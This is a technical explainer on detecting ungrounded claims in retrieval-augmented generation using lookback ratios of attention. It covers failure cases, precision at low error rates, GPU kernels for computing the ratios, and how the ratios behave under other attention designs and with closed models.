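Suppose a model given an article writes the date "1987" twice, and the second mention gets 0.1 of its influence directly from the article, 0.1 from the rest of the prompt and 0.8 from the first mention. If the first mention got 0.9 of its influence from the article, the article's total influence on the second is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the model had invented the date and the article's influence on the first mention was only 0.2, the total would be 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. The direct influences on the second mention are the same in both cases, so if attention followed them, the lookback ratio there would be the same whether the model was repeating a fact or an invention.

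Information from the passage can also reach the output indirectly, through other parts of the prompt. If the question comes after the passage, the question's tokens can attend to the passage while the model processes the prompt. Attention to the question may then bring in information from the passage, which a ratio that counts only attention to the passage would leave out. This might be another reason Geissler and colleagues got better results when they counted attention to the whole prompt.

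Walker and Ewetz tested their method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with tasks that required several steps of retrieval or reasoning. It improved attribution quality by up to 40% on average compared with methods that count only direct influence from the prompt. But they describe it as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not a description of the transformer's internal computation.

The method also can't detect an invented claim from the prompt's total influence, because that total is 1 for every generated token. It doesn't count what the model learned in training as a separate source, so if a model takes a restaurant's opening hours from memory, the method still attributes all of the influence to tokens in the prompt.

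## False alarms and missed errors

A lookback-ratio detector will probably miss an error when the model attends closely to the passage but still misstates it. The detector may raise a false alarm when the model attends mostly to its own output while writing something that the passage supports.

Suppose the passage is "The clinic treated 48 patients in March and 84 in April." The whole prompt has 60 tokens, and the model has written 20. One positive head puts 80% of its attention on the prompt when the model copies a figure from the passage, but only 20% when the model adds up figures it has already written. The head's lookback ratio is 0.57 for both the correct claim "48 in March" and the wrong claim "84 in March", but 0.08 for the correct total, "132 in all".

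These percentages are invented, and a real detector might do better by combining many heads. But researchers appear not to have published results for lookback ratios by type of error, or examples of their failures. Chuang and colleagues illustrate their detector with phrases that a model added, such as "$100m (£64m)", an amount missing from the article. The table therefore shows which failures researchers have documented for other detectors and which only follow from how the ratio works.

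| Output | Situation | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "84 in March" | Right figure, wrong month | Missed error | Other detectors miss most contradictions in answers |
| "It treated children" | The passage adds that it did not | Missed error | Another detector missed a reversed meaning |
| "61 in March" | Figure from a document about another clinic | Missed error | Expected only |
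| "It gets busier every month" | Conclusion too strong for two months of data | Missed error | Another detector missed an overstatement |
| "132 in all" | Correct sum | False alarm | Another detector flagged a correct subtraction |
| "It was busier the next month" | Pronoun and restatement | False alarm | Expected only |
| "48 in March", after long reasoning | Correct figure | False alarm | Expected only |

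### Errors built from the prompt

The model presumably writes "84 in March" by attending to the 84 in the passage and copying it. The lookback ratio averages attention over the whole prompt, so it makes no difference whether a head attends to the 84 or the 48.

Models sometimes misstate information that is in their input. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a paper on long-term memory in language models, describes models that had the right date in their input but confused it with another. In a RAGTruth example, the passage gives "four to fifteen employees" as the range for one employment law, and the model's answer assigns that range to a different law. Ogasa and Arase published a similar case that their attention-based detector missed, in which the article reported that Doug Ducey had signed a law for people in Arizona, but the summary called him the governor of Texas.

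A dropped negation may be even harder to detect because the error is a missing word. If the passage adds "It did not treat children" and the model writes "It treated children", every word of the output comes from the passage except for the verb's ending.

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, show how a reversed meaning can get past a detector. Their detector hides each word of the output in turn, has a small language model look for the best match in the input, and flags the word if the match scores below 0.68. It does not use the writing model's attention. One article reported that a pharmacists' association opposed laws requiring or prohibiting its members' participation in lethal injections. The summary said the association had "urged" laws prohibiting it. "Urged" scored 0.787, higher than the 0.723 for "found", a correct paraphrase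 of "located" in another text. Yamada and Arase think the similar surrounding words caused the high score. A model writing such a sentence would probably also attend to the passage throughout, so a lookback-ratio detector could miss the error too.

A retrieval system can also supply a document about a different clinic, which treated 61 patients in March. Copying the 61 takes as much attention to the prompt as copying the correct figure, 48, so the ratio does not help detect the error. Chuang and colleagues included irrelevant documents in their question-answering prompts but did not report how often the model copied from them.

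Geissler and colleagues handle this with a separate check before the model answers. It keeps only chunks whose search score passes a threshold meant to retain about 90% of the correct ones. An AI judge accepted 59.5% of answers with the check, up from 53.0% without it, on a set of questions from experts. On one set of financial questions, the share fell from 65.3% to 49.7% because the search engine had often failed to find the right chunk. Their separate lookback ratios for each chunk might also help, since they could show that a model is attending mainly to the wrong document.

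"It gets busier every month" is a conclusion from two months of data. A model could attend to both figures while writing it, so there is little reason to expect a low ratio.

Human annotators often overlook such overstatements too. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a refined version and finds differences in 1,546 cases, including 676 in which the original annotators had marked nothing. Of the 3,540 newly marked spans, 39% were unsupported generalizations, 25% were numerical or logical inconsistencies, and 18% were inferences stated as fact. In one case, an illness had affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the model called a country a "common route" for people traveling to join an organization, but the passage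 did not support this. LettuceDetect, a detector that reads the passage and the output, did not flag that claim.

The gaps in the labels affect both training and testing. A detector trained on the original labels learns to treat many overstatements as grounded. If it flags one anyway, the test counts that as a false alarm.

Close attention to a small part of the source can even be a warning sign. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) is about models that receive a network of linked facts instead of a text. One of its two main features measures whether attention narrows to a single short path through that network. A lookback ratio could stay high then, because the whole path is in the prompt.

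### Additions and contradictions

RAGTruth's two main error types provide a test of this pattern. "84 in March" is a *conflict*, while "The clinic has six doctors" would be a *baseless* addition. If lookback ratios work by detecting that a model has stopped attending to the passage, they should catch baseless additions more easily than conflicts.

The closest available evidence comes from other detectors. The table gives the percentage of ungrounded text that each one found, counting only errors that the annotators labeled evident.

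| Detector | Answers: baseless | Answers: conflict | Business descriptions: baseless | Business descriptions: conflict | Summaries: baseless | Summaries: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogasa and Arase, attention features | 74 | 4 | 51 | 65 | 47 | 16 |
| Ogasa and Arase, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 64 | 8 | 52 | 44 | 44 | 19 |
| Yamada and Arase, word matching | 88 | 14 | – | – | 50 | 17 |

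The first two rows count tokens and the last counts characters. In answers and summaries, all three detectors found baseless additions much more often than conflicts. The fine-tuned Llama model and the word-matching detector use the text rather than attention weights, so conflicts seem to be hard to detect in general.

In business descriptions, however, the attention features found more of the conflicts than of the baseless additions, again perhaps because errors there often involve the same few details, such as whether a restaurant takes reservations. Ogasa and Arase's features cover only attention within the output, so these results don't directly show whether attention to the passage falls less during conflicts.

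*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) reports that different ways of combining attention weights suit different types of hallucination. But it calls an error "extrinsic" if the model's training data does not support it, so its categories do not match the distinction between conflicts and baseless additions.

RAGTruth's categories are also an imperfect guide to what the model attended to. Some fields in the business records are empty, and models often interpret an empty field as "no". Niu and colleagues count this as baseless, although the model has probably attended to the field. Empty fields account for about 18% of the ungrounded spans in business descriptions, and for 59% of those in GPT-4's descriptions. Conversely, some errors labeled as conflicts may include details from the model's memory. One article reported that most of 500 injured people had reached Kathmandu by road, but the model wrote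 that a team had "airlifted" them.

Researchers could use the existing RAGTruth labels to test whether lookback ratios detect baseless additions better than conflicts. They would train the detector as usual and set a threshold that flags, for example, 10% of grounded windows. Within each task, they would compare how many conflicts and how many baseless additions the detector finds, matching the spans for length, position and kind of word. They would count cases involving empty fields separately. If the detector found more baseless additions than conflicts, and the gap was wider than for detectors that read the text, this would be good evidence that lookback ratios are better suited to detecting additions.

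A more controlled experiment would keep the output fixed and change the passage. For example, the claim "The clinic treated 84 patients in March" is grounded if the passage gives 84 for March and 48 for April. Swapping the two figures makes the claim contradict the passage, and replacing them with unrelated information of the same length makes it baseless. The output and its position are the same in all three versions, so neither can explain a difference in the ratios.

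Changing the output instead would not work with the original alignment of ratios and tokens, because "48" and "84" would have identical ratios in the same place. Only the ratios at later tokens could differ. The fixed-output experiment also has a weakness, because the model has to process sentences that it might never have written. The comparison on RAGTruth would therefore still be necessary.

### Correct text that depends on earlier output

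If a model has already written that the clinic treated 48 patients in March and 84 in April, it can calculate "132 in all" from its own output without attending to the passage again. The passage supports this total without stating it, but a detector might treat the shift of attention to the output as a sign that the model made the number up.

Ogasa and Arase's attention-based detector made a similar mistake. An article reported that the average monthly benefit for retired workers was rising by $59 to $1,907. The summary correctly gave the old benefit as $1,848, but the detector flagged it. The detector does not use lookback ratios, so the example shows only that a detector based on attention patterns can flag correct arithmetic.

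A lookback-ratio detector probably cannot check the arithmetic either. With the original alignment, the number in "142 in all" would have the same ratios as "132".

Pronouns and connecting words should cause a milder version of this problem. In "It was busier the next month", "it" and "the next month" get their meaning from the model's previous sentence. A word like "however" also depends on what came before. A restatement may draw on the passage only through an earlier sentence, and the ratio does not measure this indirect use.

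These false alarms may be less common than the mechanism suggests. Grounded training examples contain many pronouns and connecting words, so the classifier can learn that some heads normally attend to the output at these points. Correct sums are much rarer in those examples, so the classifier has less chance to learn not to flag them. A detector that has learned to associate late positions with errors could also flag correct text near the end of a response.

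### Reasoning traces

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. In the clinic example, the trace might quote both figures, compare the months and check the total. The model can then write "48 in March" in its answer by attending to the trace. The lookback ratio treats the trace as generated text, so attention to it counts as attention away from the passage.

A longer output tends to raise the lookback ratio, so adding a reasoning trace can raise it even when a head gives the prompt a smaller share of its attention. A head that puts 60% of its attention on a 900-token prompt has a ratio of 0.143 after 100 output tokens. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning come before those 100, the same split of attention gives a ratio of 0.778. Even if the prompt's share drops to 10%, the ratio is 0.206. The share would have to fall below about 7% for the ratio to be lower than it was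 without the trace.

A detector trained on short responses could make both kinds of mistake when a response includes a reasoning trace. Heads that attend almost entirely to the trace might cause false alarms, while the trace's length could raise the ratios of other heads and hide real errors. There appear to be no tests of lookback ratios on text models with reasoning traces.

Evidence from image models suggests that a model may pay little attention to the source when it reasons before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports that R1-Onevision-7B put less than 4% of its attention on the image while writing answers and attended mainly to its reasoning. The correlation between the hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the answers was over 0.96. In such a model, low attention to the source would be normal, so it could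 not by itself identify a bad answer. A detector would also need to check the reasoning, where many of the errors seem to begin.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that attention to the image fell as reasoning chains got longer, while attention to the instructions rose. If the same happened in a text model, the original lookback ratio could miss part of the change, because it counts attention to the instructions together with attention to the passage.

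A low ratio after a long trace might also be a correct warning. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a long list of keys and values. The prompt either named the key to look up or required the model to solve a math problem to find it. The models usually solved the math problem but were much worse at reporting the right value afterwards. Many still got it wrong when given the correct key and the exact beginning of the entry. The clinic model might likewise work out that it needs the March figure and then fail to copy it.

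Whitecross and Rahimi trained models to insert quotations as they reason, and required each quotation to copy text exactly from the prompt or the earlier output. With short inputs, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on tasks that required reasoning before a lookup rose from 23.0% to 97.6%. Exact copying does not guarantee that the model picks a relevant sentence, so it could still, for example, quote the April figure when the March figure is needed.

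Reasoning can also weaken detectors that rely on a model's confidence. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step reasoning on three multiple-choice tests. With reasoning, two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained for reasoning, gave more correct answers, but their token probabilities became worse at identifying the wrong ones, with AUROC falling by 0.04 to 0.09. Part of the drop may have occurred because reasoning had already corrected the easier mistakes. The study did not test lookback ratios, and its questions came without a passage.

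A detector for reasoning models would probably need separate ratios for the trace, like those Mi and colleagues calculate for different parts of the input. It would also need training examples with traces of realistic length.

### True facts from memory

If a passage doesn't say when a clinic opened and the model writes "The clinic, which opened in 1998, treated 48 patients in March", the opening year is ungrounded but may be true. A detector of ungrounded claims should flag the year even if it is true, but flagging a true year is a false alarm for a detector of false claims.

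A span that the passage does not support may still be true. Niu and colleagues give the examples of a local officer's name and the claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. In question answering, the share of ungrounded spans that may be true was 37% for GPT-3.5 (33 of 89) and 25% for Llama-2-7B (251 of 1,010).

A lookback ratio gives no obvious way to separate true additions from false ones, because neither comes from the passage. Telling users that the passage does not support a claim would be safer than telling them that the claim is wrong.

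### How many flags are correct

As with single tokens, most flags are false alarms when few windows are ungrounded, even if the detector is fairly good. Suppose 5% of windows are ungrounded, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of grounded windows. Out of 1,000 windows, 50 are ungrounded, and the detector flags 40 of these. It also flags 190 of the 950 grounded windows, so only 40 of the 230 flags, about one in six, are correct.

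In general, if $p$ is the share of ungrounded windows, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of grounded windows that the detector flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

With the same recall of 80% and false-alarm rate of 20%, the result depends heavily on $p$:

| Ungrounded windows | Correct flags per 1,000 windows | False alarms per 1,000 windows | Share of flags that are correct |
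|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

A rate of 5% is realistic for RAGTruth, where 3% to 5% of test-set tokens are ungrounded and the share of ungrounded windows is somewhat higher.

The rate of unsupported claims in answers varies a lot between models. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds ungrounded spans in 51.2% of the RAGTruth answers by Llama-2-7B but in only 4.4% of those by GPT-4. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that 21.9% of the responses from a Korean financial service contained hallucinations.

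These figures count whole responses, so the share of windows that are ungrounded is much lower. In a 100-token response with one ungrounded phrase of five tokens, 12 of the 93 windows are ungrounded. If 21.9% of responses were like this and the rest had no errors, 2.8% of all windows would be ungrounded, and about one flag in ten would be correct. At GPT-4's rate of 4.4%, about one flag in 45 would be correct, because there would be fewer errors to detect but about as many false alarms.

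The example also assumes a more accurate detector than the Lookback Lens has been on an unfamiliar task. If the scores of grounded and ungrounded windows follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of ungrounded windows while flagging only 20% of grounded ones requires an AUROC of about 0.88. At the 0.66 that Chuang and colleagues measured for windows on an unfamiliar task, the detector would have to flag about 60% of grounded windows to catch 80% of ungrounded ones. If 5% of windows were ungrounded, about one flag in fifteen would be correct.

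At a recall of 80%, the detector could flag only about 4% of grounded windows if half of its flags were to be correct. At the default threshold, it has sometimes flagged almost nothing and so missed unsupported claims.

False alarms also add up within a response. A 100-token response contains 12 non-overlapping windows. If each had an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, 93% of fully grounded responses would contain at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but many correct responses would still carry a warning.

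Detectors that read the text have the same problem with rare errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whole answers from RAGTruth. The model flagged 86% of the answers that contained ungrounded text, and 48% of its flags were correct. About 18% of the test answers contained ungrounded text, so it must have wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. With the same error rates, if only 5% of answers had contained ungrounded text, about 18% of its flags would have been correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and newer ones may well make fewer false alarms.

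## What is needed to run the detector

The Lookback Lens needs the attention weights of every head at every output step, and labeled responses from the same model to train on. Most software that serves language models doesn't store these weights, and companies that offer a model only through a chat window don't usually share them.

### Labeled responses

Chuang and colleagues say the detector needs about 1,000 to 2,000 labeled examples, which they consider feasible. The number needed depends on how often the model makes errors. Llama-2-7B-Chat made errors in about half of its 1,000 summaries, but a model that errs in 5% of its summaries would have to write 10,000 to produce as many with errors. Labeling all 10,000 would still cost less than $100 at the price Chuang and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's labels, which was under a cent per response.

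Automatic labels can be much less accurate on harder material. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a set of questions with passages of up to 94,000 characters, and had several people label each answer. A commercial language model's labels matched the final human labels for only 74.9% of the answers. However, a detector fine-tuned on the model's labels did nearly as well as one fine-tuned on the human labels, with an F1 of 0.64 compared with 0.66.

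It is also worth checking how well response length alone predicts the labels. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) reports that length had an AUROC of 0.72 for whole answers in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

A Lookback Lens for a new model usually needs new labels. *LEMON* can do without them, although a small number improves it further.

### Why fast kernels do not return the weights

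A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The simplest attention kernel writes a head's whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to calculate the softmax, then writes and reads the resulting weights. For long texts, this takes a lot of memory and time. Serving programs such as vLLM therefore use kernels based on FlashAttention, as Blum, Silberstein and David explain in *OrigaMI* (2026). These kernels process the tokens in small blocks, keep each block's scores in a small, fast memory on the chip, and discard them after use.

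The difficulty is that a softmax weight depends on the total over all tokens, which the kernel doesn't have until the last block. It gets around this with running values. Let $m$ be the highest score so far, $\ell$ the running total of the exponentials and $O$ the running sum of the value vectors $v_j$, each multiplied by its exponential. For a new block $J$ with scores $s_j$, the new maximum $m'$ is the larger of $m$ and the highest score in the block, and the kernel updates

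$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j\in J}e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad O \leftarrow e^{m-m'}O + \sum_{j\in J}e^{s_j-m'}v_j.$$

After the last block, $O/\ell$ is exactly the output the simple kernel would have calculated. Each attention weight would be $e^{s_j-m}/\ell$, but the blockwise kernel has already discarded the scores from the earlier blocks.

A lookback ratio doesn't need the individual weights. It needs only their sum over the prompt, and Volodichev and colleagues showed that the kernel can calculate this along the way with one more running value:

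$$A \leftarrow e^{m-m'}A + \sum_{j\in J,\ j\le N}e^{s_j-m'}.$$

This is the update for $\ell$, restricted to the $N$ prompt tokens. The prompt mass is $A/\ell$, and the ratio is computed from that mass and the two token counts.

For example, suppose the prompt has two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the output has two with scores of 3 and 1, and each pair is a block. After the first block, $m$ is 2, and $A$ and $\ell$ are both $1 + e^{-2}$, or 1.135. The second block raises $m$ to 3, so the kernel multiplies both values by $e^{-1}$, which gives 0.418. It then adds 1.135 to $\ell$ but nothing to $A$. The prompt mass is 0.418/1.553, or 0.27, which matches an ordinary softmax over all four scores.

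### How much there is to store

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. If the prompt is 4,000 tokens and the output is 200, each head has 4,000 attention weights at the first output step and 4,199 at the last. Over all 200 steps, that makes 819,900 weights per head and about 840 million in total.

| What the software keeps | Numbers | Memory at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full square map, including the prompt's own rows | 18 billion | 36 GB |
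| Weights at the output steps | 840 million | 1.7 GB |
| One ratio per head and output step | 204,800 | 0.4 MB |
| Ratios for the latest eight tokens | 8,192 | 16 KB |

Calculating the ratios as the model produces the 840 million weights, instead of storing the weights, reduces the number of stored values by a factor of about 4,100. The full square map is far larger because it also includes attention between prompt tokens, which the detector doesn't use. Common research software returns this full map when someone runs a finished text through a model and requests the attention weights. For Qwen3-8B and a text of 8,400 tokens, Volodichev and colleagues put the map's size at 152 GiB, more than their 94 GB GPU could hold.

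ReDeEP, a 2024 detector that combines attention to the passage with an estimate of how much the model relies on what it learned in training, stores full attention maps. Chen and colleagues ran it on the 645 test answers in TRIVIA+ with a 95 GB GPU, and it ran out of memory on 14% of them with Llama-2-7B and 22% with Llama-2-13B. These failures are consistent with the size of the models and maps. At 2 bytes per number, the 13B model takes about 26 GB, and a full map for its 1,600 heads would fill the rest of the GPU's memory at around 4,600 tokens. For the 7B model, the limit would be around 6,300 tokens.

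Chen and colleagues gave the unprocessed answers a neutral score of 0.5. ReDeEP's AUROC on TRIVIA+ was about 0.60 with either model, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 on RAGTruth. The neutral scores probably explain only part of this drop, since long passages are hard for other detectors too. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers, its F1 was 0.71 for passages under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. Some of that difference arises because fewer of the answers for long passages were bad, 28% instead of 40%.

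A lookback-ratio detector built on ordinary research software will run out of memory like this, but the problem is avoidable. A simple improvement is to calculate the weights for one layer at a time, reduce them to ratios and delete them. Volodichev and colleagues compared this approach with their kernels on a 7,200-token text that included a 785-token response. The layer-by-layer approach added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB of memory, while their kernels added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB.

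Their kernels are also more precise, because the ordinary route rounds the weights before adding them. The average error in the prompt mass was about 0.002 in the worst case they tested. This rarely matters, but the lookback ratio is sensitive to small errors when nearly all the attention is on the prompt. With 4,000 prompt tokens and 200 output tokens, a change in prompt mass from 0.990 to 0.992 moves the ratio from 0.83 to 0.86.

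### The cost in time

Volodichev and colleagues timed the extraction of features for five detectors, including the Lookback Lens, from every head of Qwen3-8B. Extraction added 16% to the time for one pass over a 2,000-token text and 1.4% at 35,000 tokens. On short texts, most of the extra time is a fixed overhead of about 60 milliseconds from the Python code around the kernels. Better engineering could remove most of this overhead. Extracting the lookback ratio alone should take less time, because some of the other features require the GPU to calculate every score a second time.

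However, these kernels process a finished response all at once, so they could check an answer before a user sees it but can't yet stop a model mid-sentence. The running values would also work token by token, but the researchers have not written the kernel for that.

*LEMON* runs while the model generates text. On Llama-2-13B, it made each step take 6% to 8% longer, depending on the version. This includes the time to extract the attention weights with a slower kernel, update the network of tokens and run the detector. The detector took only 0.3 of the 2.6 milliseconds that the faster version added. A lookback detector needs the weights but not the network, so it should add no more time in the same setup.

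The overhead is this low partly because a model generating text calculates only one row of attention weights per head at each step. The measurement also comes from a single question in RAGTruth, where question-answering prompts are usually short. With a long passage, the slower kernel has many more weights to write out.

Blum and colleagues tested a heavier load on Llama-3.1-8B, with inputs of about 16,000 tokens and outputs of about 2,000. Recalculating the attention weights increased the time per output token by 22.7%. Their kernel, FlashInspect, works inside vLLM and increased the time by only 4.9%. But FlashInspect saves time and memory by exporting only weights above a threshold, so it is unsuitable for lookback ratios in its present form.

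Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and a head spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over 4,000 prompt tokens and puts the other 0.1 on one of 200 output tokens. Each prompt token has a weight of 0.000225, so FlashInspect would export none of them, and the ratio would be 0 instead of 0.31. A running sum for the prompt would fix this and take less space than the list of large weights.

### Models with other kinds of attention

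The lookback ratio assumes that a head can attend to every earlier token and that its weights sum to 1. Some models are built differently, mostly to save time or memory on long texts. The effect on the ratio follows largely from the formula, but only tests can show how well a detector would still work.

In a sliding-window layer, a head can attend only to the most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a prompt of 4,000, a head that attends evenly to everything in its window has a ratio of 0.20 after 10 output tokens, 0.17 after 200 and 0 after 1,024, when the whole prompt has left the window. With full attention, a uniform head always has a ratio of 0.5. Dividing by the number of visible prompt tokens instead of all 4,000 would restore the 0.5 for as long as any are visible, but the head still couldn't attend to a passage outside the window. If the passage takes up the first 2,900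 tokens, it is outside the window before the model writes anything, and the ratio measures only attention to the rest of the prompt.

Matys and colleagues limited their texts to 4,096 tokens because some of their models use sliding windows. Their results therefore don't show how well a detector works once the passage has left the window. In models that mix sliding-window and full-attention layers, a detector could use only the full-attention layers. This might not reduce accuracy much, because the Lookback Lens did almost as well with only four of the middle layers.

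Sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier tokens at each step and gives the rest a weight of zero. The lookback ratio can still be computed, but it also depends on which tokens are selected. If a layer selects 60 of 4,000 prompt tokens and 40 of 200 output tokens and weights them equally, averaging over all the tokens gives a ratio of 0.07. Averaging over only the selected tokens gives 0.5. Either version might be useful, but a classifier trained on one would not work on the other.

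With a learned sink, the softmax has an extra term in its denominator:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The learned number $b$ absorbs surplus attention that would otherwise go to a real token. Unlike an ordinary sink at the start of the prompt, a learned sink belongs to neither the prompt nor the output. It reduces the mean attention to each by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratio, which may well be an improvement.

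Software written for ordinary attention could still get the ratio wrong. The kernels by Volodichev and colleagues calculate the output's attention mass as 1 minus the prompt's, which would count the sink as output. Suppose a head puts 0.70 of its attention on the sink, 0.05 on a 900-token prompt and 0.25 on 100 output tokens. The correct ratio is 0.022, but the subtraction method gives 0.006.

Linear attention is the most different, because it has no softmax and usually no stored list of earlier tokens. The model adds each token to a fixed-size summary instead. In the simplest version, a function $\phi$ turns queries and keys into vectors of positive numbers, and token $i$ has an implied weight proportional to $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_i)$. The prompt mass is then

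$$m = \frac{\phi(q)\cdot\sum_{i\le N}\phi(k_i)}{\phi(q)\cdot\sum_{i}\phi(k_i)}.$$

The sum in the numerator doesn't change after the prompt ends, so the software could save it once and reuse it at every step. But many versions fade older tokens, overwrite parts of the summary, or allow negative contributions. If older tokens fade, the saved sum only has to fade at the same rate. With negative contributions, the "mass" can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and the lookback ratio is no longer meaningful.

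### Closed models

If a company doesn't provide attention weights, a user can run the prompt and the finished response through an open model and calculate the ratios from that model's attention weights. The open model only has to process the existing text, which takes a single pass. It can be much smaller than the model that wrote the response, and Volodichev and colleagues got competitive results with open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The open model stays the same when the company replaces its own model, so the classifier's coefficients still refer to the same attention heads. The user still needs labeled responses and the complete passage, which can be hard to obtain if the company's own search system retrieved it.

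The reader's attention weights do not record what the writer attended to. If one model copies a date from the passage and another guesses the same date, the reader's ratios are identical for both. This matters less when the goal is to detect unsupported claims, because the passage supports the date in both cases. Support depends only on the passage and the claim, and the reader has both. The user does lose any sign that the writer was guessing, and finding such signs was the original reason for looking at attention. A small reader may also miss evidence in the passage that a larger writer understood.

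On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's AUROC with Llama-2-7B was 0.75 on that model's own responses and 0.74 on responses from all six models. With Llama-2-13B, it fell from 0.80 to 0.73. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different responses, some of which may have been harder, and because ReDeEP uses more than attention.

Lookback ratios may not be the best features to take from a reader. Volodichev and colleagues included them among 22 candidate attention features for one of their detectors, but their selection procedure kept seven others and dropped lookback ratios. However, they had already averaged each feature over the selected heads, which removes the differences between heads that the Lookback Lens relies on.

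Reading the answer afterwards could even help with models that write a hidden reasoning trace. The reader gets only the prompt and the answer, so attention to the trace can't distort the ratio. But if the writer worked out a correct figure in its trace, that figure would appear in the answer without explanation, and the detector might flag it.
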